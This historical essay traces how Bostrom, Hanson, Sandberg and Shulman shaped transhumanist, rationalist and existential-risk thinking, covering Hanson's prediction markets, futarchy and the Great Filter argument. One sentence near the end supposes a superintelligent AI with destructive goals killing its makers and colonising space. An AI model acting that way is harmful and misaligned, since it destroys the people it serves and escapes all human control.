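# Bostrom, Hanson, Shulman and Sandberg as early contributors to rationalist and existential-risk thinking

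## The four authors and the communities they wrote for

Nick Bostrom, Robin Hanson, Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman wrote much of the early work on human extinction, long-range forecasting, brain emulation (running a detailed software copy of a particular brain) and human enhancement (using technology to raise human abilities above the normal range). Bostrom, Hanson and Sandberg began in the 1990s in a small online circle of transhumanists, who think that humans may and should use technology to go beyond their present limits of body, mind and lifespan. Shulman arrived about ten years later. Two bigger movements then took up much of their work: the rationalist community, which grew around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, and effective altruism, which uses evidence and argument to find how to do the most good with given resources. The best-known term from this work is Bostrom's "existential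 risk", a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

All four had a post at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the research group that Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005 and the university closed in April 2024. Bostrom directed it, Sandberg was a research fellow, and Hanson and Shulman were research associates, a looser affiliation.

### The four authors

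Hanson (born 1959) is the oldest of the four and came to economics late. He has master's degrees in physics and philosophy from the University of Chicago and spent nine years as a research programmer at the aerospace company Lockheed and at NASA, according to his George Mason University biography page, *Robin D. Hanson*. Part of that work was in artificial intelligence. His hobby was inventing institutions. On his old home page he mentions designs for health care, law enforcement, elections and dividing household chores, and calls a scheme for betting on disputed questions his best idea. He felt that "without contacts or credentials, I wasn't getting very far", so he went back to university. He received a doctorate in social science from the California Institute of Technology in 1997 and, after two years in health policy at Berkeley, joined the economics department of George Mason University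 in Virginia in 1999.

Bostrom (born 1973) is a Swedish philosopher with a lasting interest in what could go very wrong, or very right, for humanity. His *Curriculum Vitae* shows an unusually broad education, with a first degree from Gothenburg in philosophy, mathematics, logic and artificial intelligence, a master's in philosophy and physics from Stockholm, a thesis in computational neuroscience at King's College London, and a doctorate in philosophy from the London School of Economics in 2000. His doctorate dealt with observation selection effects, which are biases in evidence that arise because only some situations contain anyone to observe them. He lectured at Yale from 2000 to 2002, moved to Oxford on a postdoctoral fellowship, and ran FHI throughout its existence. Since 2024 he has worked at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, which he founded.

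Sandberg (born 1972), also Swedish, is a computational neuroscientist who studied the brain by building computer models of it. From 1997 to 2003 he worked on a doctorate in Stockholm, formally in computer science, on neural-network models of memory, according to the University of Oxford's *Anders Sandberg*. He then worked on a Swedish travelling exhibition about the brain before Oxford hired him. His work covers the widest range of topics of the four, from the ethics of enhancement to the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. He now works at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, according to unNatural Selection's podcast interview *Neurotech*.

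Shulman (born around 1982) has worked largely outside universities. He has a philosophy degree from Harvard and attended law school at New York University. According to *Carl Shulman*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, he has worked at a hedge fund and a law firm, been a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI), directed careers research at 80,000 Hours (which advises people on careers that do good), and advised the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* dates his first post on Overcoming Bias, a 250-word piece on expert consensus, to 15 December 2006, when the blog was about a month old.

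### Transhumanists and Extropians

The word "transhumanism" goes back at least to the biologist Julian Huxley, who proposed it in 1957 for the belief that humanity could transcend itself as a species. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) traces the much older hopes behind it through the Enlightenment, with its confidence in science and individual reason, and through the British biochemist J. B. S. Haldane, who predicted in 1923 that genetics would make people taller, healthier and smarter. According to Bostrom, there was still no significant movement in the 1980s, and separate clubs for life extension, space colonisation and cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them) had little to do with one another.

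In 1988 Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of a magazine, *Extropy*, and in 1992 they founded the Extropy Institute in California. "Extropy" is a made-up opposite of entropy, the measure of disorder in physics. More wrote the first definition of transhumanism in its modern sense and drew up principles for his own version of it, including "boundless expansion", "self-transformation" and "dynamic optimism". Another principle, "spontaneous order", held that good social arrangements emerge from free choices without anyone directing them, and it gave the early Extropians their libertarian leaning. More later replaced it with "open society", which opposes authoritarian control but doesn't require a particular view of markets.

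The institute held conferences, but Bostrom thinks its email list probably mattered more. Many people first encountered transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s, and he names Sandberg and Hanson among the list's "more thoughtful regulars". Bostrom joined in the 1990s, as did Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI who later founded LessWrong. Other subscribers included Eric Drexler, who had popularised the idea of building machines atom by atom, and Hal Finney, later an early figure in cryptocurrency. They argued about uploading minds, nanotechnology, cryonics, AI and politics. Bostrom concedes that quality varied ("putting it mildly") but holds that the best exchanges were well ahead of anything then in print. As a participant he may be somewhat biased, but the claim is easy to believe because hardly any journal would publish work on these subjects.

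Subscribing to the Extropians mailing list did not make someone an Extropian. Hanson subscribed from 1991 and paid for a cryonics contract, which he reckoned gave him a better than 5% chance of living for thousands of subjective years. But he writes on his home page that "I don't sign onto any 'ism'", including Extropianism, and that he rebels against groups with "our beliefs". Later writers who call all the list's famous subscribers Extropians are classifying them by their subscriptions alone.

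Bostrom wanted a more respectable transhumanist organisation, and in early 1998 he and David Pearce, a British utilitarian who hopes to abolish suffering through biotechnology, founded the World Transhumanist Association. It was meant to serve transhumanists of all political views and to shed what critics saw as the "cultishness" of some earlier gatherings. Its founding texts were a short declaration and a long list of questions and answers. Bostrom produced the list with comments from more than fifty people, and he credits major parts and ideas to Pearce, More, the activist Kathryn Aegis and Sandberg, then a student, whom he calls a "walking encyclopedia". For its first few years the association was loosely organised and run over the internet. A 2001 meeting between Bostrom, the sociologist James Hughes and the philosopher Mark Walker led to a constitution and legal incorporation. By 2005,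 Bostrom reported, the association had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries, and volunteers did all the work.

The association also published a scholarly online journal, which became the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. Bostrom's founding paper on existential risk appeared in this transhumanist journal in 2002, several years before FHI provided an academic base for work on the subject.

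### Rationalists and effective altruists

Overcoming Bias started in November 2006 as a group blog about the habits of mind that lead people away from the truth, with Hanson and Yudkowsky as its main authors. Its *About* page gives overconfidence and wishful thinking as examples, along with the mistake of believing one has already corrected for them. Yudkowsky moved to the new site LessWrong in early 2009, and the readers of the two sites became the core of the rationalist community. Its members try to reason well, using a good deal of probability theory, and many of them regard advanced AI as the most serious danger of the century. Several members had been on the Extropians list, though many others had never heard of it.

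Effective altruism began separately, with concern about global poverty. The philosopher Toby Ord read Peter Singer's argument that anyone who would ruin a coat to save a child from drowning in a pond should also give up the price of the coat to save a child far away. Ord looked for the most cost-effective charities and found them among those fighting neglected diseases in poor countries. In *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, a book about people who work on large-scale risks, the journalist Ough (2025) describes how Ord met William MacAskill, then a graduate student, in 2009 and set up Giving What We Can, whose members give 10% of their income to charities they judge effective. This work did not require an interest in uploading or superintelligence (an intellect that far exceeds human performance in almost every field). But Ord was also one of Bostrom's early recruits at FHI, and effective altruists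 later funded much of the work on extinction risks. Many in the movement came to accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority.

The groups overlap mostly because the same people moved between them. Yudkowsky went from the Extropians to Overcoming Bias to LessWrong. Ord worked on extinction at FHI and on global poverty at Giving What We Can. Shulman wrote for Overcoming Bias, LessWrong, 80,000 Hours and the EA Forum within about seven years. But someone who gives a tenth of their salary to malaria charities may have no interest in transhumanism, and Hanson, who helped to start the rationalist movement, says he belongs to no movement. It is therefore safer to trace a particular argument from one author to the next than to assume that everyone in these groups shared the same beliefs.

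### The surviving sources

The email list itself is the best evidence for the 1990s. The LessWrong post *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* introduces a searchable copy of some 130,000 messages by about 2,000 people over roughly eight years. The successor list's archive brings the total to 256,000 messages over twenty years. The participants wrote these messages before anyone knew which of the ideas would become famous, and they include a racist email from 1996 for which Bostrom apologised in 2023. The record is incomplete. According to a reader of the post, there is a gap of about a year and a half between the two archives, and most of the links in the messages are dead. It is also a little unclear when the list began, because Hanson says he was on it in 1991, while Bostrom dates the founding of the institute that ran it to 1992.

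Personal websites preserve much material that never appeared in a journal, but their dates need checking. Hanson's home page lists his age as 48, which suggests 2007 or 2008, while its news section describes a fellowship that ended in 1999 as just finished. Bostrom's site has the slightly edited 2011 reprint of his history of transhumanism, so a reader who wants the exact 2005 wording has to find the original.

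Official biographies and CVs are good sources for degrees and jobs, but weak evidence of who first had an idea. According to Hanson's university biography, he was the first person to write in detail about creating and subsidising markets to get better estimates on important questions. That may well be right, but the biography alone can't settle it. Bostrom's CV includes a similar sentence about the ideas he pioneered. According to the entry on Shulman, effective altruists and rationalists generally admire him for the breadth of his knowledge. This is useful evidence of his standing among them, but it doesn't show whether his arguments are sound.

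Papers and blog posts are the main source for the arguments themselves. They are dated, and the blogs often preserve readers' objections. Shulman is the hardest of the four to document. Timelines Wiki covers only what he has made public, and it quotes a remark that he keeps "a giant folder of hundreds of blog post drafts". One item that Bostrom cites as a paper by Shulman seems to survive only as a video of a talk. Some of his influence came through conversations, which were occasionally recorded in notes. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Carl Shulman, August 19, 2016* (2016) is one example, though it is a staff overview of his main points and not a transcript. Anyone who judges Shulman by his publications alone will probably underrate him, and there is no good way to tell by how much.

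Bostrom and Sandberg have also written histories of groups they belonged to. Bostrom's account of transhumanism is learned and often funny about the movement's odder members, but it is partly about himself, in the third person, and an association he founded. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, is franker about his position. He calls the document an epitaph and warns that it will "not be unbiased, nor complete". He also grants that FHI was often not the only early actor in a field, and that outsiders did most of the work of building some fields. He gives only one side of the institute's quarrel with Oxford's philosophy faculty.

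Journalists add material from interviews, and sometimes express doubts about it. Ough repeats a story that Bostrom won over FHI's first donor, the computing entrepreneur James Martin, at a university dinner, but admits that Bostrom cannot remember which dinner was which and that Martin is dead. Sources can also differ on simple dates. Ough writes that Sandberg took up a desk at FHI in January 2006, while Sandberg's Oxford page places him at the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics until 2007. Both can be true, since the two groups shared an office and a research project in those years.

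### Main events, 1990 to 2024

- **1990:** Hanson helps to design a betting market inside Xanadu, a hypertext software venture.
- **1991:** Hanson joins the Extropians email list.
- **1992:** More and Morrow found the Extropy Institute.
- **1996:** Hanson sets out the Great Filter argument, about why no other civilisation is visible in the sky.
- **1998:** Bostrom and Pearce found the World Transhumanist Association.
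- **2002:** Bostrom publishes his first major paper on existential risks.
- **2005:** Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.
- **2006:** Sandberg starts work at Oxford. Overcoming Bias opens in November, and Shulman first posts there in December.
- **2008:** Bostrom and Milan Ćirković publish the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Sandberg and Bostrom publish a technical roadmap for brain emulation.
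- **2009:** Yudkowsky moves to LessWrong. Ord and MacAskill start Giving What We Can.
- **2012:** Shulman becomes a regular author at Overcoming Bias.
- **2014:** Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, a bestseller on the dangers of advanced AI.
- **2016:** Hanson publishes *The Age of Em*, a book-length forecast of a society of brain emulations.
- **2020:** Ord publishes *The Precipice*, which brings existential risk to a wide readership.
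- **2024:** Oxford closes the Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April.

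## Robin Hanson's betting markets for disputed questions, 1990 to 2003

Hanson's scheme for betting on disputed questions began as a complaint about universities. In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Hanson (1990) argued that academics win publications, grants and tenure mainly by telling other insiders a good story, whether or not it later proves correct. An outsider who was right all along may eventually earn some respect, but usually too late to save a career. Hanson, who did not yet have a doctorate, acknowledged that this might sound like sour grapes. He replied by comparing academia to a company whose anonymous competitors decide which products it can make and lose nothing when they choose badly. Nobody would expect good products from such a company, he argued, whereas investors lose money when they back a bad product.

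Hanson wanted scientists to take the same kind of risk by betting on their claims. He called the scheme "idea futures", now usually known as prediction markets. His web page *Idea Futures* dates the idea to autumn 1988 and credits others with similar earlier ideas. His essay also cites a precedent from around 1651, when chemical physicians whom the English medical schools had shut out challenged their rivals to a bet with a stake of 300 florins. The two sides would divide several hundred patients by lot, treat half each and count the funerals.

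### How idea futures would work

In the simplest version, a bank sells a pair of coupons for $10. One pays $10 if it rains on Monday and the other pays $10 if it doesn't. The bank takes no risk, because exactly one coupon will pay. People then trade the coupons separately. If the rain coupon sells for $3.20, the price implies a 32% chance of rain. Anyone who thinks the true chance is higher can expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up.

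Hanson's main example was continental drift. Alfred Wegener published the theory in 1915, geologists dismissed it as impossible, and he died an outcast in 1930, some thirty years before they accepted it. With idea futures, he could have offered a small bet at odds implying a 20% chance that a panel of geologists would vindicate him within a century. His opponents would then have had to accept that figure or stake money against it. Wegener or his children could have sold the bets once opinion began to shift, without waiting for the panel.

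The markets could also pay for research. In another of Hanson's stories, a foundation spends millions subsidising bets on the mass of the neutrino, a subatomic particle. The price implies a 5% chance that the mass exceeds a certain value. A laboratory spends $300,000 on an experiment that puts the chance below 0.1%, quietly bets against the high mass, publishes, and sells its bets for a $400,000 gain when the price falls. The foundation can therefore fund work on a question without choosing who does it. One commentator, Arthur Diamond, found it unclear how a donor would hand out money this way, so Hanson (1995) went through a sample project under three funding systems in *Reply to Comments on Could Gambling Save Science?* The scheme depends on a market big enough to repay an experiment, and science markets have rarely come close to that size.

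### Xanadu and the web game

Hanson first tried the idea on a small scale at Xanadu, the hypertext company where he was a consultant. In April 1989, just after two chemists announced "cold fusion", nuclear fusion at room temperature, he put a paper-based market on the wall of the common room. Eighteen employees and consultants bet on whether a working device would exist by 1991. Hanson recalls in Overcoming Bias' *A 1990 Corporate Prediction Market* that the price fell slowly to 7% by May 1990. The manager, Marc Stiegler, then replaced the question with one about whether Xanadu would deliver its product before the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping died, because he wanted staff to think about the risk of delay.

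That market opened at around 70%, and Deng died first. A single miss is weak evidence against any forecasting method, since events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten. But a former employee commented under the post that the active traders knew little about what was happening at the parent company, Autodesk, whose withdrawal ended the project in 1992. Traders could also see each other's bets, which may have discouraged pessimism. Hanson knows of no earlier market that existed mainly to inform non-traders through its prices.

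The Extropians' magazine printed a version of the proposal, Hanson's *Idea Futures*, which opened with questions such as whether cryonics is feasible. Gambling laws ruled out real money almost everywhere, so Hanson had suggested a game played for "bragging rights". Sean Morgan, Mark James and others in Calgary built such a game on the web, and it won a Golden Nica, the top prize at a digital arts festival in Austria, according to Ars Electronica's *Idea Futures* (1995). Players of the game, later named Foresight Exchange, wrote their own claims about science, technology and politics and traded them for play money.

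### A market maker for questions with few traders

An ordinary market needs two people who disagree and turn up at about the same time. Most of the questions that interested Hanson would attract very few traders, and a market with few traders tends to stay that way. Chen and Pennock (2012), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, point out that posting an offer in an empty market gives away information for little chance of a trade. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, proposed the market scoring rule as a solution. It is an automated market maker, a program that is always ready to trade, and a sponsor covers its losses.

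A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to the probability she gave to whatever happened. Hanson's preferred version pays b ln(r), where r is that probability, ln is the natural logarithm and b sets the size of the stakes. Her expected score is highest when she reports what she believes. A second person can then replace her report if he pays the score for the old report and receives the score for the new one. He profits if he improved the forecast and loses if he made it worse. When more people replace reports on the same terms, the payments for all the reports between the first and the last cancel out, so the sponsor's bill doesn't depend on how many people took part.

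Chen and Pennock show how to run the same rule by selling shares, each of which pays $1 if its outcome happens. Write qᵢ for the number of shares in outcome i that traders hold. The program keeps a running total, the cost function:

C(q) = b ln(exp(q₁/b) + exp(q₂/b) + … + exp(qₙ/b))

A trader pays the difference between C after the purchase and C before it. The current price of outcome i is the rate at which C rises as traders buy more of it:

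pᵢ = exp(qᵢ/b) / (exp(q₁/b) + exp(q₂/b) + … + exp(qₙ/b))

The prices always add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities.

In a market on a yes-or-no question with b = 100, C starts at 100 ln 2, or 69.3, and both prices start at 0.50. If a trader buys 50 "yes" shares, C rises to 100 ln(exp(0.5) + 1), or 97.4, so she pays the difference, about $28.10, and the price of "yes" rises to about 0.62. She gains $21.90 if the answer is yes and loses $28.10 if it is no. The scoring rule gives the same gain, since 100 ln(0.6225/0.5) is 21.9. If she believes the chance of "yes" is 62%, her expected profit is about $3, and buying more shares would reduce it.

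The sponsor loses most when traders buy only the outcome that happens:

| "Yes" shares sold | Traders have paid | Price of "yes" | Sponsor's loss if "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $28.1 | 0.62 | $21.9 |
| 100 | $62.0 | 0.73 | $38.0 |
| 200 | $143.4 | 0.88 | $56.6 |
| 500 | $431.4 | 0.99 | $68.6 |

If a market has two outcomes that start at equal prices and its liquidity parameter b is $100, Hanson's market maker can lose at most 100 ln 2, or about $69.3, however many shares traders buy. With n outcomes that start at equal prices, the limit is b ln n.

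Berg and Proebsting, who ran many of these markets at Microsoft, call choosing b "a vexing problem" in *Hanson's Automated Market Maker* (2009). A small b makes prices swing wildly, while a large one may leave them almost still. With b = 10, the sponsor would risk only $6.9, but the same 50 shares would have sent the price to 0.99.

*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson 2007) proves another advantage of the logarithm. If someone bets that it will rain on Tuesday given that it rains on Monday, the estimated chance of rain on Monday stays the same. People can therefore bet on combinations of events without changing the estimates for events they know nothing about. Covering every combination of a set of questions also costs the sponsor no more than covering the questions separately, although the computation can become very hard.

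### The Policy Analysis Market

Hanson's biggest project was designed to forecast combinations of events. In 2000 Michael Foster, an official at the US National Science Foundation, persuaded DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to fund prediction markets. Net Exchange, one of the two companies that won funding, hired Hanson and a colleague as subcontractors. Under the plan described in Hanson's *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*, traders would forecast military activity, political instability, economic growth and American involvement in each of eight Middle Eastern nations, quarter by quarter, along with a few totals such as world trade and American military casualties. This required about a hundred basic markets, and traders could link them, for instance by betting on how an American withdrawal from Saudi Arabia would affect stability there.

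In an early trial, a dozen students traded with real money for several days but made only about a dozen trades. The team then ran laboratory experiments in which six traders had five minutes to set 255 prices, and a combinatorial market maker gave the most accurate results. The market maker was designed to lose money, so the team budgeted $50,000 to subsidize it and limited bets to a few tens of dollars.

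On 28 July 2003 two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, denounced the project at a press conference. The Pentagon cancelled it the next morning. The Southeast Missourian's *Pentagon dumps plan for futures market in Mideast terrorism* reports that Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, told senators "I share your shock" but also praised the agency's imagination. Hanson writes that between the press conference and the cancellation, nobody from Congress asked whether the accusations were true or whether the team could drop the offensive parts.

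Many reports presented the project as a market in assassinations and terrorist attacks. The Washington Times (2003) called it an "online gambling parlor" that would sign up 1,000 traders that Friday and have at least 10,000 by January. According to Hanson, the plan was for 100 testers to start in September with $100 each from the project, and for public trading to start in January. *Wyden Wins in Fight Against Government Waste* (2003), from Senator Ron Wyden's office, announced the exposure of an "$8 million program", but $8 million was the sum requested for the following two years. The project's website did include the assassination of Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack, as examples of miscellaneous topics in the faint background of a sample screen.

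The project did have a link with terrorism, however. Traders would have forecast the number of Western casualties from terrorism, and DARPA had used a biological attack on Israel as an example when describing the wider programme to Congress. Hanson later studied the coverage and found that it became more favourable over time (Econlib, 2005). He took this to mean that better-informed journalists liked the project more. However, he was not a neutral judge, and publications that took longer to cover it may also have had more sympathetic writers.

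A more serious charge, made in *The Pentagon's Ill-Conceived Market* (2003), a letter to a newspaper, was that people could distort the prices to win their bets or to mislead the government. Hanson had already answered a similar objection in 1990, using the example of a food company that tries to hide evidence against peanut butter. The company can push the price down only by making bad bets, and any employee who knows it is bluffing can profit by betting the other way. In a later model, he found that uncertainty about a manipulator's aims could make prices more accurate, because it raised the rewards for informed traders. This answer depends on informed traders who are watching the market and have money to bet. In the worked example above, anyone willing to risk $28 could move an unwatched price from 50% to 62%.

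### Futarchy

Around 2000 Hanson extended the idea to government in a proposal he called futarchy, which he summed up as "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and people would bet on whether a proposed policy would raise it. If the market estimate of welfare was clearly higher with the policy than without it, the policy would become law.

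This requires conditional bets, which can be built from Hanson's original coupons. Suppose a coupon paying $1 if parliament adopts a policy costs 40 cents, and one paying $1 if parliament adopts it and unemployment then falls costs 24 cents. Dividing 24 by 40 gives an estimated 60% chance that unemployment falls if parliament adopts the policy. A matching pair of coupons gives the chance that unemployment falls if parliament doesn't adopt it.

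*Questions about Futarchy* (2005), published on Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, asked how anyone would compare thousands of proposals, and which would win if two conflicting ones both promised to raise the chosen measure of welfare. Hanson had suggested a $100,000 fee to limit the number of proposals, but that would shut out many people. A reader of Overcoming Bias objected to the vote on values, arguing that a fundamentalist Mormon who wants legal bigamy and little drug use would lose it, and even perfect forecasts would then serve goals he rejects. Ordinary democracy has the same problem, so the objection is a reason not to treat futarchy as a cure for it, but little reason to prefer the present system.

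The hardest objection is that a conditional price may not measure cause and effect. For example, American troops might have no influence on a country's stability, but commanders might withdraw them mostly when things are calm. Suppose calm and tense conditions are equally likely, the troops leave in 90% of calm cases and 10% of tense ones, and the country stays stable 80% of the time if calm and 30% if tense. The market should then price stability at 75% if the troops leave and 35% if they stay. A government that treated these prices as advice would withdraw its troops for no benefit.

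Hanson replies that the distortion depends on decision-makers knowing something that traders don't. If everyone knows just before the decision that conditions are calm, both prices should be 80%. He therefore wants decision-makers to share what they know, or trade on it themselves, before the decision. Another remedy is to decide a small share of cases at random and count only the bets on those cases, since a random choice doesn't depend on local conditions. This works in principle, but few governments would agree to decide at random whether to withdraw an army.

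### Betting after 2003

Rationalists most readily took up the personal side of Hanson's proposal, that people who make confident claims should offer at least a token bet and build up a public score. On LessWrong, offering a bet became a normal way to find out how strongly someone held an opinion. LessWrong Wiki's *Prediction market* links the subject to "making beliefs pay rent", Yudkowsky's phrase for asking what a belief leads one to expect. Many rationalists also practise calibration, checking that about 70% of the things they call 70% likely happen. Hanson's theory of disagreement gave them another reason to take differences of opinion seriously. Betting works less well for the disasters that worry them most. Hanson noted in 1990 that few people would bet on nuclear war destroying civilisation, because they couldn't rely on the banks to survive and pay.

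Markets on scientific studies provided a better test. The economist Anna Dreber and her colleagues set one up after one of them brought up Hanson's essay in a bar, according to Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2015). Traders bet on which psychology findings would fail when other researchers repeated the studies. A later team did the same for 21 social-science studies from *Nature* and *Science*, and the market again predicted the results very well, according to Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2018). Simply Statistics' *Prediction Markets for Science* (2015) had objected that most bettors would not have run an experiment and so would contribute only opinions, but the traders' opinions evidently contained information that the journals had missed. The questions in these markets, unlike Wegener's, had clear answers within a fairly short time.

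American intelligence agencies also came back to the idea through their research arm, IARPA. It funded a market on foreign events called DAGGRE from 2011 to 2013, with about 300 users a month, and then a larger one on science and technology called SciCast. Hanson, Twardy and colleagues (2013) describe both in *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets*. Companies have had less success. Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* finds a mixed record at Google and elsewhere, although public election markets performed well even with some very large traders. Hanson's formula has been adopted more widely than the institutions he proposed, and Gnosis' *LMSR Primer* documents its use in software for blockchain markets.

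By 2025 prediction markets were a large commercial business. Kalshi and Polymarket took bets on elections, economic figures and sport, and several American states were fighting Kalshi in court over whether its sports contracts were illegal gambling. Most of this trading is gambling or hedging, whereas Hanson wanted sponsors to pay for answers to important questions. Futarchy has been tried on a much smaller scale, mainly in cryptocurrency organisations, and no national government has adopted it. MetaDAO, which started in 2023, accepts or rejects each proposal by comparing what traders would pay for its token if the proposal passed and if it failed. The blockchain network Optimism tested play-money markets for choosing grant recipients in 2025.

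## The Great Filter argument, 1996 to 2021

In the summer of 1996, while still a doctoral student, Hanson began writing about why there is no sign of life beyond Earth, and argued that this absence was a warning about the human future. Scientists had puzzled over it since 1950, when the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues over lunch where everybody was. Even slow ships could cross the galaxy in a small fraction of its age, so if civilisations were at all common, one should have reached Earth long ago.

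In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) argues that life on Earth moves into every niche it can reach, and that people have done the same as their technology allowed. Some of our descendants would therefore probably colonise the stars, even if most preferred to stay at home, and would rebuild asteroids, and perhaps whole stars, in ways that distant astronomers could see. Hanson gave humanity better than a one in a thousand chance of starting such an expansion within a million years. Yet everything astronomers observe looks natural, so none of the roughly billion trillion stars seems to have produced a civilisation that expanded in this way.

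Hanson listed nine steps from dead matter to an expanding civilisation: a suitable star system, self-copying molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, present-day humanity, and colonisation. Experts had plausible accounts of why each step was fairly likely. But if all those accounts were right, the sky would be full of colonists, so at least one step must be extremely improbable. Hanson called this the Great Filter. If it lies behind us, humanity has been very lucky, but if it lies ahead, nearly all civilisations like ours fail and ours probably will too. Finding extraterrestrial life would therefore be bad news, because it would suggest that the early steps are easy.

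### The threads on the Extropians list

Hanson's web page is dated 15 September 1998 at the top and 15 September 1996 at the bottom. None of its references is later than 1996, so most of the text is probably from that year. He posted a draft to the Extropians list in August 1996, just as David McKay and colleagues reported possible traces of ancient microbes in a meteorite from Mars. Most scientists now doubt that report, but at the time it made the argument seem rather urgent.

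Michael Wiik, a list member, objected on 10 August that people might satisfy the urge to explore inside computers and never bother with space. Three days later Bostrom, signing himself "Niklas", urged every transhumanist to read the paper and then looked for ways around its argument. Even if life had arisen separately on Earth and Mars, he suggested, humanity might still have a good future if the filter lay at a later stage of evolution, if advanced beings stayed at home with virtual reality and electrical stimulation, or if they expanded in ways we can't see. He also worked out roughly how the failure of radio searches should affect the estimate.

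Hanson answered within three hours. He added the point about radio searches to the paper, citing Bostrom, and told Wiik, "As Anders said, even VR navel-gazers will want more and more hardware". "Anders" is almost certainly Sandberg, who signed messages in the same thread over the next two days. The paper also mentions the navel-gazers and thanks Sandberg by his full name. Replying to Bostrom, Sandberg doubted that virtual reality would trap every species, since the danger might be peculiar to minds like ours. He also wondered whether stars might be artificial power generators. Hanson asked why, if so, simple physics explained them so well, and Sandberg suggested that very advanced technology might look natural.

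By 20 August Hanson had rewritten the draft so often that he apologised to the list, because ten readers had probably seen ten different versions. Bostrom called the new one among the most stimulating transhumanist documents he had read, but thought it relied too heavily on social science. He argued that beings who could alter their own motives might behave unlike anyone in history, and that new technology might make a society stable enough to suppress colonisation permanently. Hanson replied that if only one civilisation in a thousand escaped this fate, an enormous filter would still need explaining. His reply has held up well, because an explanation based on civilisations' choices has to cover practically all of them, and nobody in the thread could say why they would all choose alike.

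On 21 September Hanson told the list that if the filter lay ahead, humanity would have about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of starting a lasting wave of colonisation. In that case, he wanted Extropians to be "obsessively focused on finding and avoiding disaster scenarios". He recommended *The End of the World*, a new book by the philosopher John Leslie, as a catalogue of possible disasters. Bostrom had remarked in August that it would be interesting to list the ways intelligent life could destroy itself, and he published his own list in 2002.

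### Hard steps

One reader, John K. Clark, had suggested that the improbable step might be the evolution of an animal with both a big brain and hands. Hanson objected on 20 August that this step had followed the previous one very quickly, which seemed odd if it was so unlikely. Two days later he posted an excerpt explaining why this objection is much weaker than it looks. The excerpt builds on a model that the physicist Brandon Carter published in 1983.

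Suppose a burglar has one hour to open two locks, one after the other, by trying combinations at random. The first lock takes 10 hours on average and the second takes 100. The burglar will open both within the hour only about once in 2,000 attempts. When that happens, each lock takes about 20 minutes on average, with about 20 minutes left over. Both locks are so hard that each is about equally likely to open at any minute of the hour. All the ways of dividing the hour between the first lock, the second lock and the time left over are therefore about equally likely, so the harder lock takes about as long on average as the easier one.

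Hanson's published example has five locks with one to five dials:

| Lock | Usual average time | Average time when all five open within an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One dial | 0.6 minutes | 0.58 minutes |
| Two dials | 6 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| Three dials | 1 hour | 12 minutes |
| Four dials | 10 hours | 14 minutes |
| Five dials | 100 hours | 14 minutes |

About 14 minutes remain at the end. In general, suppose that n hard steps have to happen in order within a time T, and that their average times a₁ to aₙ are all much longer than T. The chance of completing them all is about

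Tⁿ / (n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ)

and when it does happen, each step takes T/(n + 1) on average, as does the time left over.

A step that took a few hundred million years on Earth may therefore have an expected time of many billions of years. A long wait between steps doesn't show how hard they were either. Part of the original objection still holds, because a step that took far less time than the others was probably not hard. Bostrom applied this reasoning to tool-using intelligence, and in his final text Hanson allows at most one hard step of this trial-and-error kind in the last hundred million years.

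Hanson arrived at about nine hard biological steps. They could explain the whole filter if each had an expected time of about 30 billion years, if 1% of stars were suitable, and if humanity had a 1% chance of neither destroying itself soon nor permanently banning colonisation. He thought most of the filter was probably biological, and so behind us. But the filter is so large that a small share of it ahead of us would be enough to doom us, and in his illustration humanity still has a 99% chance of failure.

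### What a filter ahead would mean

Bostrom (2008) presented the argument in *MIT Technology Review* in *Where Are They?*, crediting Hanson with the term "Great Filter". He hoped that probes to Mars would find nothing, writing that "dead rocks and lifeless sands would lift my spirit". Bacteria that arose independently on Mars would show that life starts easily, which would rule out one of the most plausible past filters. A fossil trilobite would rule out several more. The discovery would reveal much less if life on Mars and Earth shared an origin.

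Bostrom also answered the objection that intelligent life must be common because it arose on the one planet we have studied closely. Every observer lives on a planet where intelligence arose, whether that happens on one planet in ten or one in a million billion, so our own existence is poor evidence of how common it is. He did not think travel times could explain the silence either. Self-copying probes could reach every planet in the galaxy in a couple of million years at a tenth of the speed of light, or in about twenty million at a hundredth. Both are short compared with the billions of years that evolution takes.

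A danger can be serious for humanity without being a plausible filter. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are poor candidates because some civilisations would be lucky and survive them. The fall of an empire is also unlikely to be the filter, since a thousand years' delay makes no difference. Bostrom's best guess was a technology that nearly every civilisation discovers and almost none survives. He included superintelligent AI with destructive goals in his list of existential risks, but it fits this role badly because an AI that killed its makers could colonise space itself, and we would expect to see the results. Katja Grace, a researcher on AI forecasting, raised this objection in 2010.

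Hanson had hoped that a warning would help humanity avoid the danger. Shulman (2012) argued in *Future Filter Fatalism* that it mostly would not. He used an old story in which a man meets Death in Damascus and flees to Aleppo, where Death had expected to meet him all along. Similarly, if almost every civilisation at our stage fails, the plans such civilisations usually adopt must fail too.

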